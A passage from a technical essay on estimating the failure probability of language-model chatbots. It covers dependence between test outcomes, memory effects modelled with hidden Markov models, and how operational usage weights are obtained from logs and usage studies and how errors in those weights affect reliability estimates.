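Independence of test outcomes is different from independence of beliefs about subdomains. An assessor who learns that a model is bad at Python will probably expect it to be bad at C++ too, so beliefs about the two failure rates are dependent. But if both rates were known, one failed Python task might not help predict the next task's outcome. HIP-LLM, the statistical model of Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues, treats task outcomes as independent given the failure rates, beliefs about subdomains of the same domain as dependent, and beliefs about different domains as independent. An assessor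 who thinks that skill at coding and skill at law are correlated can put both under one larger domain. Clearing the chat between tests helps make outcomes independent, but doesn't affect whether the beliefs should be.

### Doubts about independence

The effective sample size depends on $\rho$, but a series of tests without failures contains no information about how failures cluster. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, developed a method for an assessor who suspects dependence but can't measure it.

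They use a model by the statistician Jerome Klotz with two unknowns, the failure probability $Q$ and the probability $\lambda$ that a failure follows a failure. If $\lambda = Q$, outcomes are independent. If $\lambda$ is larger, failures come in clusters, and so do successes. To keep the overall failure rate at $Q$, the probability of a failure after a success must be $(1-\lambda)Q/(1-Q)$. The chance of $n$ successes in a row is therefore

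$$(1-Q)\left(1-\frac{(1-\lambda)Q}{1-Q}\right)^{n-1}$$

For a system that fails on 1% of demands, the chance of 500 clean tests changes dramatically with $\lambda$:

| $\lambda$ | Chance of 500 successes |
|---|---|
| 0.01 (independent) | 0.7% |
| 0.5 | 8% |
| 0.9 | 60% |
| 1 | 99% |

At $\lambda = 1$ every outcome repeats the first one, so 500 tests are worth no more than one.

In *conservative Bayesian inference*, the assessor states a prior for $Q$ and the probabilities that outcomes are positively or negatively dependent. Many joint priors for $Q$ and $\lambda$ fit these statements. Salako and Zhao find the one that gives the lowest confidence, after the tests, that $Q$ is below the required limit. In this worst case, positive dependence keeps bad systems' failures out of the tests, and negative dependence makes failure-free test runs less likely for good systems.

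They tried three priors with an average $Q$ of one in 10,000, and gave positive and negative dependence a probability of 5% each. When they assumed independence, confidence that $Q$ was below one in 10,000 rose towards certainty as clean tests accumulated. The conservative confidence rose to a peak and then fell towards zero. They proved that this fall happens whenever the assessor gives positive dependence a nonzero probability.

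An invented example with only three possibilities makes this less strange. Before testing, an assessor thinks there is an 80% chance that the system is good, with $Q$ at one in 10,000 and independent outcomes. There is a 15% chance that it is bad, with $Q$ at one in 1,000 and independent outcomes, and a 5% chance that it is equally bad but that all the tests have the same outcome. Bayes' theorem then gives:

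| Clean tests | Confidence that the system is good |
|---|---|
| 0 | 80% |
| 5,000 | 90% |
| 20,000 | 68% |
| 50,000 | 10% |

A few thousand tests without a failure nearly rule out a bad system with independent outcomes. But even a good system should fail about five times in 50,000 tests. If it never fails, the better explanation is that something is wrong with the tests, which may all be too easy or have an oracle that misses failures. Doubting independence therefore partly means doubting the test cases and the oracle.

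Salako and Zhao's follow-up, *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022), also covers tests with some failures. They found that a clean run can sometimes give less confidence than a run with a few failures. In the example above, one failure among 20,000 tests would prove that the outcomes are not all the same, and confidence that the system is good would jump from 68% to almost 100%. In general, though, each extra failure greatly increases the number of tests that a claim requires. They also found that assuming independence is sometimes harmless, and that testing is futile if the assessor starts with too little confidence in the system.

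The falling confidence is best treated as a warning to check the tests, because it depends on a prior that assigns zero probability to the system never failing. When Salako and Zhao allowed for that possibility, their preliminary results with and without the independence assumption were much closer. Few people would accept that possibility for a language model, but language models rarely pass 50,000 tests without a failure anyway. The Klotz model also cannot represent software updates or failures that recur at particular times.

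### A system that stays the same

The assessor must test the same system that people will use. For a language-model service, the system includes the model's weights, its standing instructions, the settings for random word choice, the documents it can search, any filters, and the rules for routing requests between models. A provider can change some of these without telling customers. Zhao cites a study by Chen and colleagues that found ChatGPT's behaviour differed substantially between versions only months apart.

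A change to the system can make the old estimate too high or too low. It can also raise accuracy in one subdomain and lower it in another, so a check on the overall benchmark score may miss it. If the provider updates the system halfway through the tests, the result is an average over two versions and may not be accurate for either.

The obvious solution is to keep the version constant, record its configuration and test again after any important change. Nuclear engineers restart their tests after a correction, but this would be expensive for a chatbot that changes every week. Zhao suggests light monitoring between full test campaigns. The oracle needs a version record too, because an update to a model judge can change the measured failure rate while the chatbot stays the same.

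### A fresh start for every demand

If a service keeps its history from one demand to the next, tests in fresh sessions may not measure the failure rates that users experience. Earlier conversation can reduce failures, for example by supplying details the customer would otherwise have to repeat, or increase them if the model builds on an earlier mistake. The estimate may therefore be too high or too low, and one demand's outcome may depend on another's. One fix is to treat a whole conversation as one demand and clear the history before the next, as in Zhao's billing example. If the real service remembers customers between conversations, the tests should include that memory.

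To examine the effect of memory, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues asked 300 BoolQ questions in one session and sent the whole conversation, which grew to about 200 kilobytes, with each new question. They then used HIP-LLM to compare a success rate of 0.915 for a system that resets with rates of 0.940 and 0.945 for one that retains context. With the weights from the worked example, raising the BoolQ rate from 0.915 to 0.945 increases the system's success probability by 0.411 × 0.03, or about 1.2 percentage points.

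The higher rates are settings for a sensitivity analysis, based on the assumption that dependence grows in proportion to the length of the history. The authors don't clearly present them as measured accuracies, so they don't show that memory makes a model more accurate. Even if they were measured, a difference of three points on 300 questions is only nine answers, which could easily be chance. The analysis also changes the success rate while still treating outcomes as independent, so it can show how a change in one subdomain affects the system figure, but not how much uncertainty dependence would add.

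A more direct attempt came from Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Memory-Dependent Reliability of LLMs*. They use a *hidden Markov model*, in which a conversation is always in one of a few unobserved states, each with its own success rates. After every task it stays in its state or moves to another, with fixed probabilities. If $\theta_s$ is the success rate in state $s$ and $A_{sr}$ the probability of moving from $s$ to $r$, the chance of $n$ successes from state $s$ is

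$$R_s(n) = \theta_s \sum_r A_{sr}\,R_r(n-1)$$

with $R_s(1) = \theta_s$. A conversation in a bad state tends to stay there, so failures cluster.

Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.2 the same four datasets as in the HIP-LLM study, in one long conversation for coding and another for reasoning. To choose the number of states in their statistical model, they fitted it to the first 70% of each conversation and checked how well it predicted the rest. They chose three states for Claude's reasoning and GPT-5.2's coding, and one state, which means independent outcomes, for the other two conversations. In Claude's reasoning conversation, the states had success rates of 95%, 66% and 16%, and the chance of staying in the same state from one task to the next was at least 94%. HIP-LLM, which assumes independence, gave a much narrower range for Claude's reasoning reliability.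 The researchers conclude that ignoring dependence may lead to overconfidence.

The principle is sound, but their evidence for dependence in these conversations is weak. Giving the hidden Markov model three states instead of one improved the prediction score for Claude's reasoning by only about 0.3%. On artificial data with strong built-in dependence, the model improved the score by about 3% over HIP-LLM.

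The wider range is not good evidence of dependence either, because at least part of the extra width must come from the additional unknowns in the three-state model. Randomly shuffling Claude's reasoning results should destroy any dependence on order, yet it increased the width of the 95% range from 0.218 to 0.228. On artificial data with no dependence, the three-state model still gave a range almost six times as wide as HIP-LLM's.

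If memory matters in real use, the operational weights are not enough to determine reliability, because they give the frequency of each kind of demand but not the order. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues give the example of a coding assistant whose tasks are 70% writing code and 30% debugging. People usually debug code that the assistant has just written, and they ask for more debugging when that code is wrong. A test that mixes the tasks at random in the same proportions would miss this pattern and could make the assistant look more reliable than it is.

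## Where do the operational weights come from?

Testing can show how often a chatbot fails on refund disputes, but not how often customers raise them. The operational weights have to come from separate evidence about use, which may range from a log of a million conversations to one manager's guess.

### Musa's procedure

Musa's 1993 article builds a profile in five steps:

1. The *customer profile* lists the kinds of organisation that buy the system and the share of use that comes from each.
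2. The *user profile* divides that use among groups of people who use the system differently, such as account holders and shop staff.
3. The *system-mode profile* divides it by operating mode, such as daytime service with staff on call and night-time service without them.
4. The *functional profile* divides each mode's use among tasks as users see them.
5. The *operational profile* restates these as tasks that the software carries out, which Musa calls operations.

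Each share is a proportion of the level above, so a branch's weight is the product of the shares along it. For example, a developer might sell the billing chatbot to phone companies, which account for 90% of conversations, and travel agencies, which account for 10%. If refund disputes make up 5% of the phone companies' conversations and 70% of the travel agencies', their total weight is 0.90 × 0.05 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 11.5%.

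Musa (1999) gives the example of Fone Follower, a service that forwards phone calls to its subscribers. One operation, a voice call answered by a subscriber without a pager, has a probability of 0.18. Unanswered calls go to a pager, if there is one, and then to voice mail. The software handles each case differently, so the profile treats them as separate operations.

This suits software with a fixed set of functions. A language model accepts any text, so the assessor has to invent the list of functions, and the class for inputs that fit none of them matters more.

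### Logs, forecasts and declared profiles

For a system already in service, the best source is usually a random sample of logged demands, sorted into subdomains. However, Zhao notes that logs may contain few examples of important kinds of task and that privacy rules limit what an assessor can learn about particular users. Deliberately collecting more of the rare cases helps, as long as the assessor corrects for the oversampling.

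A new system has no log. Strigini and Littlewood suggest replaying demands recorded on a similar system, and for the billing chatbot these could be the phone company's records of calls to its human staff. But customers may ask a chatbot about things they would never have called about. A survey can reach people who haven't used the system yet, but it only records what they expect to do.

Expert judgement works better for some systems than for others. Engineers who know a physical plant well can often say how frequently each control function will be needed. For systems that work closely with people, Strigini and Littlewood warn that forecasts are often wrong, because users use new functions in ways nobody foresaw.

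An assessor can also declare a profile, as *More Agents, More Reliable?* does with weights of 20% and 80% for two classes of chemical. A declared profile isn't evidence about actual use, but it lets the assessor state the failure probability on the condition that use has that mix. A conditional claim can be enough for a contract. Strigini and Littlewood recommend putting the profile in documents that the client approves, which prevents a dispute if the software later proves unreliable only because the client uses it differently.

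HIP-LLM uses dataset sizes as weights. These are only a stand-in for real use, and Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues state that the weights aren't meant for real deployments. If DS-1000 had contained 2,000 data-science problems instead of 1,000, coding would have had a higher weight even if people used chatbots in the same way. Using dataset sizes did let the researchers compare HIP-LLM with earlier methods on the same data.

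### What people use chatbots for

An assessor without logs might borrow weights from public studies. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji et al., 2025) was OpenAI's first detailed study of what its users do with the chatbot. It covered 1.58 million messages that adults sent from consumer accounts between May 2024 and July 2025, according to a summary titled *What ChatGPT Users Want*. Anthropic built a tool called Clio to collect similar statistics while protecting privacy, and now regularly publishes figures on how people use its Claude models. The 35% in the table comes from Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 Report* (2026), and the figures for coursework and personal use come from PPC Land's *Experienced Claude users succeed 10 more and the gap is widening*.

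| Service | Kind of use | Share |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Practical guidance, seeking information and writing together | nearly 80% |
| ChatGPT, 2024–25 | Computer programming | about 4% |
| Claude.ai, early 2026 | Computing and mathematical tasks | 35% |
| Claude.ai, early 2026 | Personal use | 42% |
| Claude.ai, early 2026 | Coursework | 12% |

The rows come from different classifications, so they overlap. Programming is a small part of ChatGPT use, while computing is a large part of Claude use. The two categories aren't identical, but there is clearly no single usage profile for "chatbots" that an assessor could look up.

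The weights also depend on whose conversations are sampled. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (2026) compared Australian conversations in WildChat, a public research collection, with OpenAI's worldwide figures. Writing made up 38% of work-related conversations in the Australian data and 40% in OpenAI's. Across all conversations, however, the Australians asked for less practical guidance and did more writing and self-expression. WildChat's users got free access to a chatbot in return for sharing their conversations, so the difference may have more to do with how WildChat recruited them than with their being Australian.

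A bigger problem is that public categories group demands by what people want, while subdomains should group demands that are about equally hard. *ShareChat* (2025), a study of five chatbots, uses seven top-level categories: writing, practical guidance, seeking information, technical help, self-expression, multimedia and other. "Writing" includes both a two-line email and a forty-page report. If writing is 40% of a company's demands, and its system fails on 1% of emails and 20% of reports, then writing adds between 0.4 and 8 percentage points to $Q$, depending on the mix of emails and reports, which the published share doesn't show.

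The unit of counting can also change the weights. OpenAI's *Data download* says its newer figures come from a uniform sample of messages, whereas the 2025 study sampled conversations and then picked one message from each, so the reported shares differ somewhat. The effect could be large for the phone company: if a charge question takes two messages and a refund dispute takes ten, refund disputes are 5% of conversations but 21% of messages. Anthropic describes a similar effect with its coding agent, Claude Code, which splits one piece of work into many small calls that each get their own label. The assessor has to use the same unit for the weights as for the failure rates.

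Public figures may also leave out whole products. OpenAI's *2026Q1 update* (2026) excludes its coding agent, Codex, and says this is probably moving technical work out of the figures.

### Sorting demands without knowing the answer

To count the demands in each subdomain, the assessor must be able to classify each demand from its input alone, because a log contains questions and the system's answers but not the correct answers.

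*More Agents, More Reliable?* uses subdomains whose weights would be hard to estimate from real use. Its system looks up the official hazard statements for a chemical, and the subdomains are chemicals with one statement and chemicals with more than one. The researchers can sort their test cases this way because they know the official record, but nobody can sort a log of new chemicals without first looking up the answers. The researchers suggest that a real deployment would need subdomains based on a feature visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule.

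Sorting by the system's own answers would be worse. Suppose 80% of chemicals have several statements, and the system reports only one for a tenth of these. The single-statement class would then contain 28% of demands instead of 20%. Each mistake moves a demand from the harder class to the easier one, so a system that makes more of these mistakes would appear to have easier work.

If the assessor switches to molecular size, the failure rates must also be measured by molecular size, because a weight for large molecules can't be combined with a failure rate for chemicals that have several statements. Experts could instead look up the correct answers for a random sample of logged demands. But then they could also check the system's outputs on that sample and estimate $Q$ directly, without any weights.

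### Errors by an automatic classifier

Few assessors can sort a large log of conversations by hand, so most use an automatic classifier, often another language model. *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), a study of India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan that shares its title with the 2025 paper, tested its classifiers on 194 conversations that people had labelled by hand. The classifier for purpose (work, coursework or personal) had a kappa of 0.82. Kappa measures agreement beyond chance, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for none. The classifier for the user's intent had a kappa of only 0.55, and only 35% of the conversations it labelled as self-expression belonged in that category.

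The errors don't simply cancel out, because a common class has more members to lose than a rare one. Let $c_{jk}$ be the probability that the classifier puts a demand from subdomain $j$ into subdomain $k$. The share of the log with label $k$ is then

$$r_k = \sum_j p_j\, c_{jk}$$

Suppose the phone company's classifier labels 3% of charge questions as refund disputes and 10% of refund disputes as charge questions. It will then label 0.05 × 0.90 + 0.95 × 0.03 = 7.35% of all questions as refund disputes, almost one and a half times the true share of 5%.

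One correction is to measure the $c_{jk}$ on hand-labelled examples from each subdomain and solve the equations for the $p_j$. With two classes this is the same algebra as for an imperfect oracle, and it gives (0.0735 − 0.03)/(1 − 0.03 − 0.10) = 5%. The correction works badly when the classifier can hardly tell two classes apart, because small errors in the $c_{jk}$ then become large errors in the weights, which can even come out negative.

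Another method is to take a random sample of demands with each label and check what each one really is. Of the phone company's conversations labelled "refund", 61% really are refund disputes, as are 0.54% of those labelled "charge". The weight is then 0.0735 × 0.61 + 0.9265 × 0.0054, which is again 5%. Most of the checking should go into the larger class. If an expert checked 200 "charge" conversations and found one refund dispute, the true proportion could still be nearly 3%, which would add more than two percentage points to the weight. These proportions change whenever the mix of demands changes, so the assessor can't reuse them next year or for another customer. The $c_{jk}$ may still apply if the demands within each subdomain stay much the same.

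The assessor can also avoid the correction by defining the subdomain as "conversations that this classifier labels as refund disputes" and using the same classifier to sort the log and the tests. The weights are then right by definition, since the law of total probability works for any set of non-overlapping classes. But the test cases must come from real conversations. Otherwise, the mixture of genuine and mislabelled disputes in the tests will differ from the one in use.

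### How precisely a log fixes a weight

Even a log with every demand sorted correctly is only a sample of use. If $m_k$ of the $M$ logged demands fall in subdomain $k$, the natural estimate of $p_k$ is $m_k/M$. A Bayesian assessor also needs a prior, which for a set of shares is usually a Dirichlet distribution. This prior acts like $s$ extra demands, with a fraction $t_k$ of them in subdomain $k$, so the estimate becomes $(m_k + s\,t_k)/(M+s)$.

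There is rarely a good reason to pick one value of $t_k$ over another. In the *imprecise Dirichlet model*, which *More Agents, More Reliable?* recommends for usage logs, the assessor fixes only $s$ and lets $t_k$ take any value between 0 and 1. The estimate then has a range:

$$\frac{m_k}{s+M} \;\le\; E[p_k] \;\le\; \frac{m_k+s}{s+M}$$

With 20 refund disputes among 100 conversations and $s = 2$, the range is 20/102 to 22/102, or 0.196 to 0.216. It looks reassuringly narrow, but it covers only the choice of prior. Another hundred conversations might easily contain 14 refund disputes or 27. An ordinary 95% confidence interval covers this sampling error and is much wider:

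| Log | Imprecise Dirichlet range, $s=2$ | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2 of 10 | 16.7% to 33.3% | 6% to 51% |
| 20 of 100 | 19.6% to 21.6% | 13% to 29% |
| 200 of 1,000 | 19.96% to 20.2% | 18% to 23% |

An assessor who uses only the middle column in the final claim will therefore overstate the evidence in the log. The model is more helpful for a subdomain that never appears in the log, because it gives a range of weights from 0 to 2/102 (about 2%) instead of a weight of zero.

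Both columns are calculated as if the log were a random sample of future use. A hundred conversations from the day of a billing error would give the same intervals, but the weight would be very misleading.

### Weights for combinations of conditions

Subdomains often depend on several features, and the frequency of each feature doesn't determine the frequency of their combinations. If 2% of the phone company's customers write in Welsh and 5% of conversations are refund disputes, Welsh refund disputes could be anywhere from 0% to 2% of conversations. Multiplying the two shares gives 0.1%, which is correct only if customers who write in Welsh dispute refunds as often as everyone else. In Strigini and Littlewood's example of a hospital program, 45% of patients are male and 10% are pregnant, so multiplying would make 4.5% of the test cases pregnant men.

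The number of combinations quickly becomes unmanageable for a system that works in the physical world, such as an obstacle detector on a train. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) proposes a way to handle them. An *operational design domain* is the set of conditions in which a system should work, and an *ontology* is a structured list of the things that can occur there and their features. Wiesbrock adds a probability for each combination to the ontology and calls the result a *probabilistically extended ontology* (PEON), a name he and Jürgen Grossmann had already used in 2024.

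An algorithm calculates the probability of each combination of features from two inputs. The first is the separate distribution of each feature, such as how often it snows and how often it is warm, which weather records supply. The second is a rough statement of how the features depend on each other. For example, snow might fall on 5% of days and 60% of days might be warm, with the rule that it never snows when it is warm. If snow and warmth were independent, 3% of days would be warm with snow. Under the rule, all the snow falls on cold days, so 5% of days are cold with snow, 35% are cold without snow and 60% are warm without snow.

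Usually many joint distributions fit the separate ones, so the algorithm needs a way to choose. Suppose the modeller believes that temperature $T$ roughly follows a curve $F(t)$ over the time of day $t$. Among all joint distributions $p(T,t)$ with the right separate distributions, Wiesbrock picks the one that minimises

$$\sum_{T,t} |T - F(t)|\; p(T,t)$$

which is the average distance from the curve. This is an *optimal transport* problem, for which standard methods exist. A noise setting can then spread the probability more widely around the curve while leaving the separate distributions as they were.

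The modeller can easily add a feature or split a class, because the algorithm then recalculates every combination. But the weights of the combinations depend partly on the curve and the noise setting, and checking these requires data on features that occur together, not just separate weather records for each feature.

Wiesbrock would keep dividing classes until the system is about equally likely to fail on every case within a class, but admits that this is hardly possible to do systematically. A poor approximation of real use can be worse than none, although he argues the opposite. In his example, an image classifier recognises 95% of cats and 85% of dogs, and Germany has about four cats for every three dogs, so its true accuracy is 90.7%. A tester who wrongly believes that 90% of the animals are dogs would estimate 86%, which is much less accurate than the 90% obtained by weighting cats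 and dogs equally.

So far, Wiesbrock has demonstrated the method on a simplified railway, but has not yet compared it with conventional testing on a real AI system. The method should suit trains better than chatbots, because weather services can supply data on how often trains will face different conditions, and no similar source exists for what customers will ask a chatbot.

### Different users and changing use

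Refund disputes have a weight of 11.5% for the developer who sells to phone companies and travel agencies, which gives a $Q$ of 3.2%. This is an average across customers, but the phone companies see a rate of 2.0% and the travel agencies 14.3%. Strigini and Littlewood accept such an average for predicting the total number of failures across all customers, but not for deciding whether a system is safe to use at one particular site.

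Published breakdowns by group may need converting before they can be used as weights. OpenAI reports what share of the messages on each topic came from each age group in September 2026, but the weights for an age group are the shares of its own messages that are on each topic. For example, if young adults send half of all messages about homework and 40% of all messages, and homework makes up 10% of all messages, then homework is 0.5 × 0.10/0.40 = 12.5% of what young adults send.

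For small groups with little data, Zhao suggests statistical models that also use data from similar groups while keeping the differences between them. If these models still can't give a definite number, he would use a range of plausible profiles.

Profiles also change over time, sometimes quickly. Between November 2025 and February 2026, the ten most common tasks on Claude.ai fell from 24% of conversations to 19%, according to Anthropic. PPC Land reports that coursework fell from 19% to 12%. School holidays explain part of the drop in coursework, which was 12 percentage points in countries on a break and 5 in countries where school was in session. A Super Bowl advertising campaign had also brought in many casual users. The holiday effect should reverse when term starts, but the new users may stay.

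Individual people's use also changes over time. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) found that participants began with a few kinds of task and gradually moved on to more sensitive ones, including physical and mental health. A profile from a pilot with new users may therefore miss some of the demands that matter most a year later.

Zhao recommends that a profile have a date, a list of its gaps and a set of events that trigger an update. Some triggers are decisions the assessor can know about in advance, such as launching in a new country, taking on a new type of customer or adding a feature. People will use the new feature, and Strigini and Littlewood point out that it can also change how often they use the old ones.

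Other changes show up only in the log. If the true share of refund disputes is 5%, a random monthly sample of 1,000 conversations will usually put it between 3.6% and 6.4%, so a result of 8% would be a good reason to re-examine the weights. An assessor who reacts to every result outside the usual range has nearly an even chance of at least one false alarm a year, so they should set wider limits or wait for a second unusual month. Growth in the catch-all class deserves particular attention because customers may have found a use nobody has tested.

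Strigini and Littlewood note that the old failure rates still apply if the system behaves the same way within each subdomain, so an assessor who updates the weights only has to redo the sum. The assessor needs new tests if the demands within a subdomain have changed, for instance if refund disputes used to be about late trains and are now about cancelled cruises.

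## How do errors in the weights change the result?

An assessor who takes the weights from a log, a forecast or a manager's guess will get at least some of them wrong. Let $\hat p_k$ be the weight that the assessor uses for subdomain $k$, $p_k$ the true share of demands, and $\delta_k = \hat p_k - p_k$ the error. If the failure rates are exactly right, the error in the system failure probability is

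$$\hat Q - Q = \sum_k \hat p_k q_k - \sum_k p_k q_k = \sum_k \delta_k q_k$$

Both sets of weights sum to one, so the errors sum to zero. An assessor who gives one subdomain too much weight must give others too little. Subtracting the same constant $c$ from every failure rate therefore leaves the result unchanged:

$$\sum_k \delta_k (q_k - c) = \sum_k \delta_k q_k - c\sum_k \delta_k = \sum_k \delta_k q_k$$

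Errors in the weights affect the result only through the differences between failure rates on each kind of task. If a system fails equally often on every kind, wrong weights don't change the result.

With two subdomains, the error in the estimate of $Q$ is $\delta$ times the gap between their failure rates. The phone company's uncorrected classifier gave refund disputes a weight of 7.35% instead of 5%, and the chatbot fails 19 percentage points more often on refund disputes than on charge questions. The estimate is therefore too high by 0.0235 × 0.19, or about 0.45 percentage points. The error would be the same for a chatbot that failed on 21% of charge questions and 40% of refund disputes, because the gap is also 19 points.

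### An upper limit on the error

An assessor rarely knows each $\delta_k$, but may have a rough idea of how much weight is in the wrong place. That is enough for an upper limit:

$$|\hat Q - Q| \;\le\; \tfrac12 \sum_k |\delta_k| \,\times\, (q_{\max} - q_{\min})$$

To prove it, let $c$ be the midpoint between the highest and lowest failure rates. No failure rate is further from the midpoint than half the gap, so $|q_k - c| \le \tfrac12(q_{\max}-q_{\min})$ for every $k$. Then

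$$\Big|\sum_k \delta_k q_k\Big| = \Big|\sum_k \delta_k (q_k-c)\Big| \le \sum_k |\delta_k|\,|q_k-c| \le \tfrac12\,(q_{\max}-q_{\min})\sum_k |\delta_k|$$

Half the sum of the absolute errors is the total weight that the assessor has put in the wrong place. (The half is there because each misplaced point appears twice, once where it is missing and once where it is extra.)

For example, suppose charge questions, refund disputes and roaming questions have failure rates of 1%, 20% and 5%. Their true weights are 90%, 5% and 5%, but the assessor uses 93%, 4% and 3%. Three percentage points of weight are in the wrong place, and the highest and lowest failure rates differ by 19 points, so the error in the overall failure rate can't exceed 0.03 × 0.19, or 0.57 points. The actual error is 0.27 points. It would reach the limit only if all three points had moved from refund disputes to charge questions.

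Calculating the limit requires the true highest and lowest failure rates. If a subdomain has had only a few tests, its measured failure rate could be far off, and so could the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

Another limit does not depend on the gap. If every weight is within 20% of its true value, so that a true 5% is entered as something between 4% and 6%, then $\hat Q$ is within 20% of $Q$, because $\sum_k |\delta_k| q_k$ is at most $0.2\sum_k p_k q_k = 0.2\,Q$. For the phone company, that is about 0.4 points. The limit based on the gap is tighter if the assessor gives refund disputes a weight of 4% or 6% instead of the true 5%. Only one point of weight is then in the wrong place, so the error is at most 0.01 × 0.19, or 0.19 points.

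### Moving the weight of one reading test

Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues examined the effect of the weights within the reasoning domain of their example. They kept the test results fixed and gave RACE-H, the high-school reading test, a weight of 0.10, 0.517 or 0.90, with the rest going to BoolQ. They present the results as curves, but the success probabilities follow from the accuracies they report:

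| Weight of RACE-H | GPT-4o | Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 87% | 89% |
| 0.517 | 72% | 87% |
| 0.90 | 59% | 85% |

The weight changes by 0.8 for both models, but GPT-4o's accuracies on the two tests differ by 35.7 points and Sonnet 4.5's by only 6. GPT-4o therefore loses 0.8 × 35.7, or about 29 points, and Sonnet 4.5 loses about 5. GPT-4o's large drop depends on its doubtful accuracy of 55% on RACE-H. If the correct figure were 82%, the drop would be about 7 points.

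The researchers conclude that Sonnet 4.5 is robust within reasoning, but it is not robust to every change in use, because it succeeds on 87% of reasoning tasks and only 48% of coding tasks. If coding and reasoning swapped weights, so that coding made up 85% of demands instead of 15%, Sonnet 4.5's success probability would fall from 81% to 54%. GPT-4o's would fall less, from 68% to 47%. It makes little sense to call a model robust without naming the change in use, because a model can be insensitive to one change and very sensitive to another.

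The researchers had also expected the estimate to be less sensitive to the weights for general-purpose models than for models trained for particular domains. They tested only general-purpose models, so this expectation is untested.

A buyer who only needs to choose between two models can often tolerate large errors in the weights. The error in the difference between models A and B is

$$\sum_k \delta_k\,(q_k^A - q_k^B)$$

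which is zero if one model beats the other by the same margin everywhere. On the reported accuracies, GPT-4o is the better choice for reasoning only if RACE-H has a weight below about 3%. A buyer who is sure that the true weight is somewhere between 20% and 80% can therefore choose Sonnet 4.5 without knowing it any more precisely.

### A rare subdomain

Small weights can matter a great deal when a system is otherwise reliable. Suppose a much better chatbot fails on 0.1% of ordinary conversations, but on 30% of those about the account of a customer who has died. If these make up 0.1% of all conversations, then

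$$Q = 0.001 \times 0.3 + 0.999 \times 0.001 = 0.0013$$

If they make up 1%, then

$$Q = 0.01 \times 0.3 + 0.99 \times 0.001 = 0.0040$$

An error of less than one percentage point in the weight has roughly tripled $Q$. The absolute change is only 0.27 percentage points, but a company that expected 13 failures in every 10,000 conversations would get 40, most of them in conversations with bereaved families.

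Improving the chatbot on ordinary conversations increases the relative error in $Q$. If the chatbot never failed on them, $Q$ would be proportional to the weight of the rare subdomain, so a weight ten times too low would make $Q$ ten times too low.

An assessor can't tell from a short log which weight is right. A sample of 100 conversations has a 90% chance of containing none about a dead customer if the true weight is 0.1%, and a 37% chance if it is 1%. With 1,000 conversations, those chances fall to 37% and 0.004%. An assessor who finds none among 1,000 can therefore rule out a weight of 1%, if the log is a random sample of the right customers.

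Kamavaram and Goševa-Popstojanova (2003), in *Sensitivity of Software Usage to Changes in the Operational Profile*, also argue that the least used parts of a system need the most care. They point out that code which seldom runs often handles errors and recovery. In one example, an online shop has occasional and heavy buyers. For occasional buyers, the "Pay" function accounts for 0.23% of steps through the site. They calculated an upper limit on how far a change to the heavy buyers' profile could move each function's use. The limit was 107 times the original share for "Pay" but only 0.86 times for "Browse".

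These are worst-case limits, not observed changes, and they can be far larger than the actual changes. In another example from the same paper, a three-part program from the European Space Agency, the limit on the relative change for the rarest component is 81%, but calculating the component's use under both profiles gives a change of only about 8%. The component whose use changed most, by about 19%, was not the rarest. In the shop, the limits on the absolute change are similar for every function, at 24 to 31 points, so the very large figure for "Pay" comes mostly from dividing by a very small share. The argument about error handling is still good, but the calculations add little support for it.

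### How the error grows over a run

If each demand is an independent draw from the whole mix, the run reliability is $R(n) = (1-Q)^n$, and a small error in $Q$ builds up with every demand. An error of $e$ in $Q$ changes $R(n)$ by a factor of roughly $\exp\!\big(-ne/(1-Q)\big)$. For the chatbot with the rare subdomain, the two possible weights give:

| Demands $n$ | $R(n)$ if the weight is 0.1% | $R(n)$ if the weight is 1% | Difference |
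|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.9% | 99.6% | 0.3 points |
| 100 | 88% | 67% | 21 points |
| 500 | 52% | 14% | 39 points |
| 1,000 | 27% | 2% | 25 points |
| 2,000 | 7% | 0.03% | 7 points |

The difference between the two estimates, in percentage points, is largest at around 400 demands. It then shrinks because a run without failures becomes unlikely with either weight, but the ratio between the estimates keeps growing. By 2,000 demands, the higher estimate is over 200 times the lower one. For less reliable systems, large differences appear after far fewer demands. Raising the weight of RACE-H from 0.10 to 0.90 cuts GPT-4o's chance of ten successes in a row from 26% to 0.5%, and Sonnet 4.5's from 33% to 19%.

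The build-up does not happen if each user stays in one subdomain. In that case $R(n) = \sum_k p_k (1-q_k)^n$, where $p_k$ is the share of users in subdomain $k$, and the error is $\sum_k \delta_k (1-q_k)^n$. As before, this error cannot exceed the total misplaced weight, because the probabilities $(1-q_k)^n$ all lie between 0 and 1. In the example, confusing 0.1% with 1% changes the average run reliability by at most 0.9 percentage points, however long the run. An assessor who wants to estimate run reliability should therefore find out whether the hard demands come from a few users or are spread among all of them before worrying about a weight.

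### Sampling error in the log

Chance also affects the weights. Suppose the log is a random, correctly sorted sample of $M$ demands. Replace each logged demand with the failure rate of its subdomain, so that every charge question becomes 0.01 and every refund dispute 0.20. The average of these $M$ numbers is exactly $\hat Q$. One such number has mean $Q$ and mean square $\sum_k p_k q_k^2$, and averaging $M$ independent numbers divides the variance by $M$. Therefore

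$$\operatorname{Var}(\hat Q) = \frac{\sum_k p_k q_k^2 - Q^2}{M}$$

The numerator is the variance of the failure rate between subdomains. It is zero when all the failure rates are equal, as the error formula requires. The weights are not independent, because a log with a larger share of refund disputes than usual must have a smaller share of other tasks. An assessor who treats the weights as independent will get a variance that is too large, even when all the failure rates are equal.

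For the phone company, the numerator is 0.0017. With a log of 1,000 conversations, $\hat Q$ has a standard deviation of 0.13 percentage points around a true value of 1.95%. For the travel agency, which has a more even mix, a log of the same size gives a standard deviation of 0.28 percentage points around a true value of 14.3%.

The failure rates are also estimates. If the assessor runs $N_k$ independent tests in subdomain $k$, the variance of the measured failure rate there is $q_k(1-q_k)/N_k$. When the tests are independent of the log, the two sources of uncertainty add up:

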